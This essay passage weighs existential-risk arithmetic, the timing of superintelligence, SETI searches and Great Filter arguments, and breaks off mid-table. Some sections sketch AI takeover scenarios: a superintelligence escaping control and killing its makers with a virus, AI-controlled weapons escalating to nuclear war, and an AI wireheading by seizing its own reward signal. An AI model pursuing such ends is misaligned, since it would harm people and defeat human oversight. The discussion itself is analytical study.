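Cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is worth the same however high the risk is. Halving it from 20 to 10 per cent gains half a century's value, or 0.5v, and so does halving it from 2 to 1 per cent. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only one century's value. A cut of one percentage point, by contrast, gains 0.05v when the risk starts at 20 per cent and 0.5v when it starts at 2 per cent. Such a cut achieves less in a more dangerous world because the people it saves will probably die in a later disaster.

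Advocates of space settlement would reply that later centuries will be worth far more than this one. If settlers spread in all directions, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time. Thorstad calculated that if value grows as fast, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth 60.5v when the risk is 20 per cent per century, and 75 billion v when it is 0.02 per cent. Growth therefore produces astronomical value only when the risk is already low, because a civilization must survive long enough to expand. At a tenth of light speed, probes would need at least 6,500 centuries to cross the galaxy. A civilization would have about 1 chance in 10^630 of surviving that long if it faced a 20 per cent risk each century, compared with 1 in 670 at a risk of 0.1 per cent.

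The gain becomes vast if the danger is temporary. Sagan had written of a "time of perils" that some civilizations survive. Suppose that it lasts for N centuries with risk r, after which the risk falls permanently to a much lower level, s. The future after the danger is worth V = v(1 − s)/s, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) V

The first term is at most fv, but the second has no upper limit. If the danger ends with this century, N is 1 and the second term is fr × V, the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the entire safe future. Bostrom reasoned in essentially this way in 2003. The table gives Thorstad's results for a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk when r is 20 per cent.

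| Risk per century after the danger | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1 per cent | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01 per cent | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

He compared the two extremes to a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. Spending heavily on survival makes sense if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left.

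The cosmic case for AI risk depends on this assumption that the danger is temporary. If people build a safe superintelligence this century but face equally serious dangers in the next, their gain is only fv by Thorstad's formula. Proponents expect a larger gain. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the arrival of superintelligence "probably the last challenge we will ever face", because one with good goals could protect civilization from all later dangers.

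Thorstad doubted the usual reasons for expecting risk to fall. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but neither explained how wisdom would reduce risk as far as the argument requires. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, but his model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while most pessimists blame technology. Colonies on other planets would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes. However, Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from natural disasters this century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with a total risk of 1 in 6, and settlers on Mars would be unlikely to stop a machine that had taken over the Earth. Thorstad did not refute the AI version of the argument, because he left for another occasion the question of whether AI could itself end the danger. But he did identify what its defenders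 have to prove, which is that some system would keep civilization safe for millions of years without becoming a danger itself.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* objects that Thorstad's conclusion holds only if we are nearly certain that risk will never fall almost to zero. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the danger ends within two centuries and leaves a future worth 10 million centuries like this one. Under the formula, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is then worth about 1,600v. A second reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to think humanity either very likely or very unlikely to survive for a billion years.

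The critics' arithmetic is right, but nearly all the expected value then comes from the scenario in which humanity becomes safe, so Thorstad's main point still holds. Someone who thinks every century will be as dangerous as this one cannot use that danger to show that preventing extinction now has astronomical value.

### Unborn people, tiny chances and weak evidence

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined one war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and another that kills everyone. He judged the second many times worse, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. People who don't regard the absence of future lives as a loss will see a much smaller difference.

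Supporters of Parfit's judgement need not claim that creating a life is as good as saving one. In a conversation published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2014), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said he thought creating a life was less good, but "not an order of magnitude worse". With 10^38 lives at stake each century, counting each as a thousandth of an existing life would still give the equivalent of 10^35 existing lives. The argument fails only for someone who gives unborn people no weight, or almost none, or who expects so much suffering in the future that more lives would make it worse.

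*A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste* points out that the waste could be in the quality of future lives rather than their number. Machines or tyrants might leave a large population permanently worse off, which is a reason for concern even if adding people has no value. This reply applies to bad futures but not to extinction, and it faces a problem that Bostrom mentioned in a footnote to his 2003 paper. Any choice that greatly changes history also changes who meets whom and which children they have, so the bad future would contain different people from the good one. On a strict view that counts only harm to particular individuals, nobody in the bad future is worse off for that choice. But the same reasoning would excuse burying leaky nuclear waste that will poison people in three centuries, which is a good reason to doubt the strict view.

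Another objection is to multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous payoffs. A 1 in 10^40 chance of securing 10^58 lives has an expected value of 10^18 lives, so by this reasoning it is better than a certainty of saving everyone now alive. Philosophers call the willingness to accept such bets fanaticism, and many take it as a sign that something is wrong with judging bets this way.

Defenders of work on AI risk can reply that they are not making this kind of bet, because they think the danger is substantial and that a large effort could noticeably reduce it. They also don't need the most speculative payoffs, since Newberry's estimate of 10^14 lives doesn't depend on starships or digital minds. The objection is therefore strong against a case that relies on digital minds in distant galaxies, but weaker against one that relies on a long future on Earth. It also has more force against a single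 donor, whose chance of making the difference is tiny, than against a government.

In *The Moral Value of the Far Future* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, found "no obvious analytical flaw" in *Astronomical Waste* and agreed that most of the good people do may come from effects on later generations. But he did not consider the argument "robust", because it relies on specific predictions about a distant future that are based on little except speculation, so he refused to let it dominate his decisions.

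Karnofsky also doubted that accepting the argument would change much. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes permanent stagnation, so almost anything that makes humanity more capable might count as reducing it. Karnofsky thought people had done more for the future by pursuing clear, nearby goods than by acting on theories about the far future, and he gave the steam engine as an example. That record is useful for comparing ways to speed up progress, but less useful for judging efforts to prevent extinction, because nobody can look back on a case in which neglecting a threat ended the species. He did think that reducing global catastrophic risks was a promising cause, and objected only to calling it clearly the best one.

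### Whether this century is the decisive one

The larger the future, the stranger it would be if its fate depended on people alive now. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) used this idea to argue against a view he associated with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, that the arrival of superintelligence will settle the fate of the accessible universe. He defined a person's influence as the expected good they can do by spending a unit of resources directly. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, a person picked at random has a one in a million trillion chance of being among the million most influential.

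Strong evidence could overcome such odds, just as seeing a shuffled pack dealt out convinces people that the cards fell in one particular order out of 10^68. MacAskill thought the claim that we live at the decisive time was more like seeing the cards fall in perfect order, which suggests that nobody shuffled them. Because people overrate the importance of their own time, he thought a mistake in the reasoning was a better explanation than a coincidence. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, the initial odds would be 1 in 100 million, and raising them to 1 in 10 would take evidence that favours the claim by a factor of 10 million. He estimated that the evidence from a typical successful medical trial favours its conclusion by a factor of about three.

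He also argued from history that a well-educated European in 1600 who wanted to help the distant future would have done better to save money for later generations, because they knew almost nothing about what threatened it. People in 2200 may see the present the same way. At a real return of 5 per cent, money invested for 200 years grows 17,000-fold. Someone who cares about the far future might therefore do better to invest than to spend on AI safety now.

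*The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (Mogensen 2022) criticized both arguments and found MacAskill's definition of influence ambiguous. The argument from odds also has a weakness if the future is vast. Roughly a hundred billion people have lived so far. If a trillion trillion are still to come, everyone alive today is among the first ten-trillionth of humanity. That would be an extraordinary position for a person picked at random, but nobody would reject it as a mistake, because it follows from the date. People who live that early, while humanity still occupies one planet, could easily have unusual influence. MacAskill accepted that such facts support the importance of the next few centuries, but he thought they gave little reason to single out the present one.

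He has since changed his mind. In a 2025 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he said he now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. His earlier scepticism had relied on broad historical trends, but people who reasoned from the details of how things work had since made better predictions about the coronavirus, solar power and AI. He also said this decade might be special because investment in AI was growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. This is the kind of specific evidence that his earlier argument required, but it gives much stronger support to the claim that AI will soon transform the world than to the claim that this transformation will determine what happens over the next billion years.

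### A case that needs no cosmic premise

Governments have a standard method for deciding how much to spend on preventing deaths, and it doesn't count people who may never be born. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley applied this method to events that would kill at least five billion people. They combined Ord's estimates for the next century (10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war) into a 17 per cent chance of at least one such catastrophe. Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85 per cent per decade. The average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

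They then considered a package of measures for the United States, including prototype vaccines, monitoring waste water for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They projected that it would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points × 5/9 | 0.055 points |
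| American lives saved, on average | 0.055 per cent of 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after ten years' discounting at 7 per cent | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 | $646 billion |

The fraction 5/9 represents five billion deaths in a world population of nine billion. The $7 million is the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation uses to value a life, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. About 80 per cent of the benefit would go to Americans already alive, so the package passes the test even if only they are counted.

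The least certain number is the 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defended it by imagining many possible worlds that fit present knowledge and asking whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They found this easy to believe, but it remains a judgement. On their cautious assumptions, the package would not justify its cost if it reduced the risk by less than 0.062 points. Very little of that cost is for AI, since they allowed at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. At their prices, that part would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000, which even someone who finds Ord's 10 per cent far too high could accept.

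Shulman and Thornley left out the cosmic argument for a political reason. In their view it "overshoots", because if the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should accept almost any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care, or pay for underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and voters would not tolerate this. Shulman and Thornley expected a policy based on cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on the cosmic argument. They proposed that governments add refuges and similar projects only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them.

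### Existing people and the timing of superintelligence

Cost-benefit analysis supports spending money on safety, but delay has a different kind of downside, because about 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returned to the interests of existing people, which he had discussed briefly in 2003. He argued that building superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for a fatal disease than playing Russian roulette.

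His simplest model gives people 40 more years of life on average without superintelligence. If it cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately, with a chance x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97 per cent

If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall from 97 per cent to 33 per cent. The higher figure therefore depends mostly on the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing.

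A second model asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the danger. Let m0 be the yearly risk of death now (1/40), m1 the risk after a successful launch (1/1,400), and k the rate at which the danger falls. Life expectancy is highest if people launch once the chance of catastrophe has dropped to

(m0 − m1)/(m0 + k)

If research removes a tenth of the remaining danger each year, k is 0.105 and the answer is 18.6 per cent. People would wait about eight months if the chance of killing everyone started at 20 per cent, and nine years if it started at 50 per cent. Discounting future years of life at 3 per cent a year lengthens the eight-month wait to about two and a half years.

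The 2003 reasoning gives a very different answer to the same problem. If a billion years of civilization are at stake and nothing else threatens them, waiting another year is worthwhile until the chance of catastrophe falls to about 1 in 100 million, which would take 160 years starting from 20 per cent. The wait shrinks to 29 years if other dangers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending civilization each year and superintelligence would remove them. Bostrom did not make this comparison. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he had planned to analyse the question from the standpoint of all possible future people, but had left it for later work "which might never get done".

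The two papers are consistent. Bostrom had already argued in 2003 that people who count only those now alive must balance safety against speed, and he later worked out that view in detail. The result shows that the cosmic premise affects more than how much AI risk matters. Without it, the case for spending on safety still holds, as Shulman and Thornley showed, but the case for a long delay becomes much weaker.

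Bostrom's more elaborate models assume that safety research will speed up once researchers can study a finished system. In these models, the best course is often to pause for months or a few years at that point, which he summarized as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warned that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret or military programmes, and said that his analysis did not by itself support any particular policy. In a response, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who was 58 and feared that AI would kill him before he reached 65, still read the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he found "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

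## Telescope searches and the claim that AI ends civilizations

The failure to find alien civilizations is a warning about AI only if astronomers have searched thoroughly enough to know that those civilizations are absent. They have looked for several kinds of technosignature, or observable trace of technology, including radio transmissions, laser light and the waste heat of huge structures, and have confirmed none. The heat searches rule out some very large civilizations, but the radio searches rule out almost nothing.

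### What astronomers have searched

Most radio searches look for narrowband signals, which concentrate their power in a much narrower range of frequencies than natural sources do. In 2020 the largest programme, Breakthrough Listen, reported on 1,327 nearby stars observed with the Green Bank telescope in West Virginia and the Parkes telescope in Australia. After the team discarded human interference, no candidates remained. Green Bank could have detected a transmitter a tenth as powerful as Arecibo's planetary radar if the transmitter's beam pointed at Earth, but it could not have detected ordinary television broadcasts.

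Those stars are about one in 75 million of the stars in the Milky Way. Green Bank's beam is roughly a seventh of a degree wide at the frequencies used, so observing its 1,138 targets covered about 1/2,000 of the sky. Each target was observed for about a quarter of an hour. The two telescopes covered 1.1 to 3.45 gigahertz, a small part of the radio spectrum. In *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, Jason Wright, Shubham Kanodia and Emily Lubar (2018) combined sky coverage, frequency, sensitivity, timing and other dimensions for the main radio searches, and compared the fraction searched to a hot tub's share of the water in Earth's oceans.

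Astronomers may also be searching for the wrong kind of signal. Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, points out that from about 1930 to 1990 a few powerful narrowband broadcasters dominated the Earth's radio output. Since then, people have switched to vast numbers of weak digital devices that spread their signals over many frequencies. A narrowband search aimed at a copy of today's Earth would probably find nothing unless its inhabitants had built a beacon.

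Laser searches have had the same result. In 2017 Nathaniel Tellis and Geoffrey Marcy reported finding no laser light in spectra of 5,600 stars from the Keck telescope in Hawaii. A laser beam is narrow, however, so they could have seen one only if it pointed at Earth.

Waste heat is much harder to hide. A civilization that runs on starlight must eventually release the energy as heat, which infrared telescopes can detect whether or not the civilization wants to communicate. Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015) examined about 100,000 galaxies using WISE, a NASA satellite that mapped the whole sky in infrared. None was converting more than 85 per cent of its starlight into heat of the expected kind, and only 50 were bright enough in infrared that they could be converting more than half. Dust warmed by newborn stars glows in the same way and is the more likely explanation for those 50. The survey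 is good evidence that civilizations using most of a galaxy's light are extremely rare, but it would have missed one that used a tenth.

Astronomers have also looked for Dyson spheres around single stars. In 2024 a Swedish-led team called Project Hephaistos searched about five million stars and found seven with unexplained extra heat. Radio observations published in 2025 showed that a distant galaxy with an active black hole appears next to one of the seven in the sky, and dust in that galaxy probably accounts for the extra heat attributed to the star.

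Searches for alien probes in the Solar System have had less attention. In December 2025 Breakthrough Listen pointed the Green Bank Telescope at 3I/ATLAS, the third known object to enter the Solar System from interstellar space, and found no artificial signal above about a tenth of a watt. But Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes* (2026) notes that much of the Solar System remains unsearched, and that AI models could scan images of the Moon for artefacts.

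### Garrett's case that AI is the filter

The best-known argument that AI could explain the silence came from Michael Garrett, a radio astronomer at the University of Manchester. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024), he assumed that other civilizations arise in the Milky Way and that all of them invent AI early in their technical history. He then described two ways AI could destroy them.

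In the first scenario, which comes before superintelligence, rival groups give AI control of weapons, the machines make decisions faster than anyone intended, and a conflict escalates into a nuclear war that destroys both the AI and its makers. In the second, a superintelligence concludes that living things take up energy and space it could use better, and removes them, perhaps with an engineered virus. Garrett doubted that merging with machines would save anyone, because he could not see what a superintelligence would gain from a slow and fragile biological partner.

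A species that lived on several planets might survive a disaster on one of them, and those living on the others could learn from it. Some planets could also serve as isolated places to test AI. But AI improves through computing and data, while space settlement is limited by energy, materials and hostile environments. Garrett expected superintelligence within decades and a self-sustaining settlement only after many decades or centuries. If every civilization develops in that order, most will die soon after they learn to use radio, so he put L, a civilization's detectable lifetime, at 100 to 200 years.

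To get the number of civilizations, he set the three astronomical factors of the Drake equation to a combined 0.1 per year. For the three factors that cover life, intelligence and technology he also used 0.1, which he called highly optimistic:

N = 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01L

If L is 100 to 200 years, the galaxy contains one or two civilizations at any time. Garrett said this was consistent with the failure of searches so far. He added that existing radio telescopes see such a small patch of sky at once that they would have almost no chance of finding so few.

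He concluded from the result that humanity should quickly establish global regulation of AI and work harder to settle other planets. He warned that without strict worldwide rules, the universe might be left with no conscious beings. In an article for The Conversation, he called his research a wake-up call and asked for rules that cover military AI too. There he put L at under 100 years, counting from 1960, when people could first signal between the stars, to 2040, his estimated date for superintelligence. He was not hopeful about enforcement, because countries have different priorities and would be tempted to cheat. In the paper, he wrote that regulation might prove impossible.

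### Whether the silence supports him

Garrett's arithmetic is correct, but it does not make AI a better explanation than its rivals. As he acknowledged, biologists suggest values for the biological factors many orders of magnitude below 0.1, and these factors are far more uncertain than the astronomical ones. The table shows the result if the biological factors come to one in a million.

| Biological factors combined | Average L | Civilizations in the galaxy |
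|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 years | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 million years | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 200 years | 0.00002 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million years | 0.1 |

In the last row, civilizations survive with their technology for a million years, but they evolve so rarely that the sky is as quiet as in the first row. The observations limit only the product of the factors, so they cannot show which factor is small.

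Even the 10,000 civilizations in the second row are compatible with the radio results. Spread evenly, they would occupy one star in 10 million. A survey of 1,327 stars would have about 1 chance in 7,500 of including one, even if every civilization were constantly beaming a signal at Earth. Excluding that row requires arguing that civilizations which last a million years would spread or build something huge.

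The claim of a short lifetime is also much stronger than it appears, because L is an average. If AI destroys 99 per cent of civilizations within 200 years and the rest last 10 million, the average is about 100,000 years, and Garrett's formula gives 1,000 civilizations. For the average to stay near 200 years, no more than about one civilization in 100,000 could last 10 million years. Someone could believe that AI will probably kill everyone on Earth and still find this implausible, since it would require AI to destroy almost every species, whatever its biology and politics.

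It is also hard to base a policy on such a filter. Some of the dead civilizations would presumably have seen the danger and passed laws against it, so if only one in 100,000 escaped, regulation would seem nearly useless. Garrett's proposals make more sense if the danger is moderate, but a moderate danger would not explain the silence. His reasons for worrying about autonomous weapons and uncontrolled superintelligence do not depend on the results of telescope searches.

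In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economist Wim Naudé drew the opposite conclusion from the lack of detected alien civilizations, arguing that humanity should accelerate AI as a precaution. He argued that any advanced civilization humans meet will probably be a superintelligence, and a dangerous one. He borrowed the novelist Liu Cixin's "dark forest" idea, in which civilizations hide because none can be sure of another's intentions or of how fast a weak neighbour might become strong.

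Naudé supported this with a simple game in which Earth chooses whether to broadcast, and an alien civilization that hears it chooses whether to reply, stay silent or attack. The aliens gain nothing by replying or staying silent, while attacking removes a possible future threat and has no downside. These payoffs guarantee that attacking is their best move. If retaliation were possible, or if an attack revealed the attacker's position to others, attacking could stop being the best move.

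### Why a hostile AI ought to be visible

The researcher Katja Grace set out a different objection in 2010, in *SIA says AI is no big threat*, based on what an AI would do after its makers were dead. If an AI escaped human control and started rearranging the reachable universe to suit its goals, Earth would have passed the whole of Hanson's Great Filter. If many planets had reached humanity's stage before, some should already have produced such an AI, and this part of the universe would look very different. Anyone who expects such an AI on Earth should therefore conclude that the hard steps are in the past.

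Grace went further and argued that the silence makes an AI explosion less likely. A large total filter is some evidence for large barriers at every stage, including future stages, but an AI could fill the universe only if it faced almost no barriers. The effect is much stronger under the self-indication assumption in her title, a disputed rule for reasoning from one's own existence.

Hanson made the basic point in passing. Whatever disaster may lie ahead, he wrote, it "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". His remark prompted *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a 2012 post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early debate about AI risk took place. UFAI stands for unfriendly AI. The post's reasoning comes down to a product of two numbers:

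visible machine civilizations = civilizations that reach humanity's stage × share that build an expanding AI

Astronomers see no expanding AIs, so the number of civilizations within view that have reached humanity's stage, multiplied by the fraction that build such an AI, must be small. If half of them build one, very few can have reached that stage, and if millions have reached it, almost none can have built one. It is therefore difficult to believe both that the filter lies ahead and that expanding AI is the main danger.

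This does not show that AI is safe. The post's argument is compatible with a universe in which intelligent life evolves on one planet in a googol (10^100) and has only a 1 in 10 chance of surviving AI. The sky would be empty, and humanity would still be in great danger. One commenter wrote that people around the Singularity Institute, then the best-known group working on the dangers of superintelligence, had always thought unfriendly AI made the silence harder to explain. If that is right, some of the people most worried about AI had already rejected the argument Garrett published in 2024.

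### Machines that die, stay home or keep quiet

Garrett's war scenario is one answer to the objection, because it leaves no machines to spread. It works only if AI helps start a nuclear war early, while AI still depends on people for power, repairs and parts. In his second route to extinction, a superintelligence kills its makers with a virus and outlives them. Garrett wrote that a machine civilization would be especially well adapted to space travel, so this route tends to produce a visible expansion, which nobody has seen.

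The machines might survive but not try to expand. A commenter on the LessWrong post gave the example of wireheading, in which an AI takes control of its own reward signal, maximizes it and pursues nothing else. The astronomer Martin Rees, whose view of machine successors has appeared in Scientific American, has also suggested that they need not be expansionist.

The astrophysicist Sergey Popov proposed a version of this idea in May 2026 in the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant*. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026), Popov expects civilizations to become so complicated that they delegate major decisions to AI. A rational AI adviser will reject settling the galaxy if the urge to do so comes mainly from prestige and romance, a view Universe Today also attributes to him. In this version, AI restrains a civilization without killing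 it, so the silence would not be a warning that AI ends civilizations.

Popov's proposal is weak because rationality alone does not determine an AI's goals. An AI whose makers valued survival, knowledge or sheer numbers could have good reasons to send out probes. Like the wireheading explanation, the proposal has to hold almost everywhere, because a single exception could fill the galaxy in a few million years.

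Other commenters suggested that the machines might expand too fast for anyone to see them coming. Light from an expanding frontier travels only slightly ahead of a frontier that moves at nearly the speed of light. For a civilization that starts a distance d away and spreads at speed v, the warning time is

d/v − d/c

An expansion at half the speed of light that began 100,000 light years away, roughly the width of the galaxy, would be visible for 100,000 years before it arrived. At 99.9 per cent of light speed, the warning would shrink to about 100 years, and most young civilizations would see an empty sky until shortly before the expansion reached them. But the same machines would have taken over most suitable planets long ago. Another commenter replied that in such a universe, most civilizations that see an empty sky should live much earlier in cosmic history than humans do. The problems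 of dust and braking that Ord raised would also be worst at such speeds.

Sergey Ivliev thinks machines would spread slowly and quietly. He is an independent researcher in Vienna with a doctorate in mathematical economics, and he used ChatGPT and Claude to help draft his paper and survey the literature. He agrees with Popov that a rational AI would have no use for an empire, but asks why it would refuse to make backups. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of light speed has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10^13 joules, about what a square kilometre of solar collectors near the Earth would gather in nine hours. Launching one a year for 10,000 years would provide one for every star within 100 light years. The probes could carry archives, genomes and tools, copy themselves only a few times each, and spend most of their time dormant.

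Such an expansion would produce too little heat for any existing survey to notice, so the surveys alone can't rule out that AI has replaced its makers all over the galaxy. But Ivliev argues that even quiet probes would have reached the Solar System by now if an old civilization nearby had ever learned to build self-sustaining industry in space. Since nobody has found a probe, he infers that no such civilization reached that stage, and that the filter probably lies before it. Controlling AI is one of the difficulties he thinks might stop a civilization from reaching it.

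His estimate of the cost is more convincing than his inference. Astronomers would almost certainly have missed a dormant ten-kilogram object on an asteroid or in the outer Solar System, and he admits that searches for artefacts are underdeveloped. Until someone carries out those searches, astronomers can hardly tell from the absence of known probes whether the galaxy has no machines or only inconspicuous ones.

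### Garrett's later explanation

Garrett (2025) later proposed a different explanation of the silence in *Blink and you'll miss it*, that AI makes civilizations undetectable by speeding up their technology. Civilizations may be common and last for aeons, but they would spend very little of that time using technology that human telescopes can recognize.

He supposed that a civilization's level of technology, K, grows exponentially at a rate α per year. Humans can detect it only while K is between a minimum, below which its signals are too weak, and a maximum, above which it uses methods they don't know how to look for. The time between the two is

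τ = (1/α) × ln(Kmax/Kmin)

Garrett guessed that technology improves a millionfold between those points, which makes the logarithm about 14. The window then depends mainly on how long technology takes to double.

| Doubling time | Growth rate α | Detectable for about |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years (before industry) | 0.007 | 2,000 years |
| 25 years (late 20th century) | 0.03 | 500 years |
| 5 years (early AI era) | 0.14 | 100 years |
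| Under 1 year (superintelligence) | 1 or more | under 20 years |

Raising the guessed improvement from a millionfold to 10^15-fold would make the windows only two and a half times as long. But nobody knows how to measure a civilization's overall level of technology, and the formula assumes that growth continues at a steady rate. Garrett lists reasons it might not, including physical limits, old infrastructure that stays in use, and societies that choose to stop.

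He then put τ into the Drake equation in place of L, with the same 0.01 in front. A window of 100 to 200 years again gives one or two detectable civilizations. In 2024 he used those numbers to suggest that civilizations don't last long. In 2025 he wrote that the silence might be explained without "rarity or self-destruction", because civilizations had moved on to something better. The observations had not changed, and they fit both explanations equally well.

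The later model explains missing radio signals better than missing heat. A civilization can abandon radio in a few decades, but because energy is conserved, it would still give off waste heat however advanced its technology. Garrett accepts this and recommends searching for waste heat and large structures, since those could last much longer than any one kind of transmitter. Because the heat would persist, his model cannot account for the lack of civilizations that use most of a galaxy's light.

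### Two other explanations from 2026

Sohrab Rahvar and Shahin Rouhani, physicists at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, tried to calculate a limit on L without assuming what ends a civilization. AI is only one entry in their list of dangers, alongside asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, began with a million Earth-like habitable planets, each able to support life for five billion years. On their most optimistic assumption, every one of them produces a technological civilization once:

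N = 1,000,000 × L / 5,000,000,000 = L / 5,000

If humanity is alone in the galaxy, N is at most 1 and L is at most 5,000 years. The paper presents this as an upper bound, not a prediction.

The limit depends heavily on its inputs. The paper treats anything from 100,000 to 10 million habitable planets as plausible, which would put the limit anywhere from 50,000 years down to 500. If only one habitable planet in a thousand produces a civilization, the limit with a million planets rises to five million years.

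The figure of 5,000 years comes from assuming that there is nobody else, not from what telescopes have failed to see. Rahvar and Rouhani calculate that two civilizations in the galaxy would need to last about 200,000 years for one to reach the other at a tenth of the speed of light. They accept that lifetimes between 5,000 and roughly 100,000 years are fully compatible with the silence, because neighbours could exist without ever finding each other.

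They also claim that signals from any civilization that broadcast within the last 100,000 years should be arriving now. That is a mistake, because a telescope sees each star at only one moment in its past. If a civilization 1,000 light years away stopped transmitting 5,000 years ago, its last signal passed Earth 4,000 years ago.

Darren Dougan, of the Big Questions Institute in Sydney, thinks that civilizations fade away because they stop having children. In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) projects that the world's fertility rate will fall from 2.2 births per woman in 2023 to about 1.35 in the 2200s and stay there. The population would drop below 10,000 around 3000, or by 2434 if the rate were 0.6. He expects the same decline in any intelligent species that reaches the top of its food chain, reduces infant mortality and invents contraception.

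Dougan's slower forecast gives a civilization roughly 1,000 years of radio, which by Garrett's formula would mean about ten such civilizations in the galaxy. But the forecast requires birth rates to stay below replacement for centuries in every group on Earth. A minority that kept having large families would make up a growing share of each generation and could eventually reverse the decline. Dougan uses Darwinian evolution to explain why successful species have few offspring, but leaves out this selection for larger families.

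He does see that AI creates a problem for his argument, since machines would take over the work of a shrinking population and could carry on without it. He replies that machines will never become conscious, so they will remain tools and stop working when their owners die out. His evidence is the empty sky, which he thinks conscious machines would have colonized. But a probe could mine an asteroid and build a copy of itself without being conscious, as long as it had suitable instructions and was reliable enough to carry them out.

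## Probability arguments about humanity's own chances

Telescopes cannot show why astronomers have found no signs of other civilizations, but several writers have tried to work out what this absence implies for humanity. Some take it as evidence that civilizations die out early, others as evidence that life very rarely begins. They disagree mostly about how little biologists know about the origin of life and whether people can count their own existence as evidence.

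### Behind humanity or ahead of it

Hanson's reasoning about the Great Filter comes down to a multiplication. Let p be the chance that a star system produces a civilization at humanity's stage, and q the chance that such a civilization goes on to spread visibly through space. The observable universe has about 10^22 stars, and astronomers see no spreading civilization around any of them, so roughly

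p × q ≤ 1/10^22

If p, the chance that a star produces a civilization like humanity's, is one in a billion, q cannot be much above 1 in 10 trillion. If p is close to 1 in 10^22, q could be as high as 1. A hopeful view of the future therefore requires that something in the past was far more improbable than it looks. It is not enough for civilizations to be rare within the galaxy, because one per galaxy would still make about 100 billion of them, and Hanson asks why none has arrived from another galaxy.

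A small q need not mean extinction. Hanson considered the possibility that travel between stars is effectively impossible, even for tiny machines. Humanity would then have good prospects of surviving, but would have to stay in the solar system.

Bostrom (2008) used the same reasoning in *Where Are They?* to explain why he hoped probes would find Mars lifeless. If life began independently on two planets of one solar system, it must have begun millions of times across the galaxy, so the origin of life could not be the filter. Fossils of more complex creatures would rule out more of the past steps. A vertebrate skeleton would rule out nearly all of them, and Bostrom thought it would be "by far the worst news ever printed on a newspaper cover".

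Suppose, for illustration, that the filter is equally likely to be the origin of life, the origin of complex cells, the evolution of animals, or something in humanity's future. The chance that it lies ahead is then 25 per cent. Finding bacteria on Mars that arose independently of life on Earth would raise that chance to 33 per cent. Finding complex cells that did so would raise it to 50 per cent, and finding vertebrates would raise it to almost 100 per cent. The bacteria would be bad news, but only moderately bad for someone who already thought the later steps were hard.

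The Martian life would also have to have started independently. Hanson noted that if a meteorite had carried microbes from one planet to the other, biologists would learn little about how easily life starts. The existence of life on Earth is not enough to determine this either, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are.

### Hard steps in the history of life

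Bostrom suggested looking for hard steps among those that happened only once and took a long time. Complex cells are a good candidate, since simple cells had existed for about 1.8 billion years before complex ones evolved from them. But Hanson showed, with a puzzle about locks, that the time a step took is a poor guide to how hard it was. His puzzle builds on a model that the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983.

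Someone has one hour to open five combination locks in order, by trial and error. The first lock has one dial and each later lock has one more, so each is ten times harder than the one before.

| Dials | Usual time to open | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
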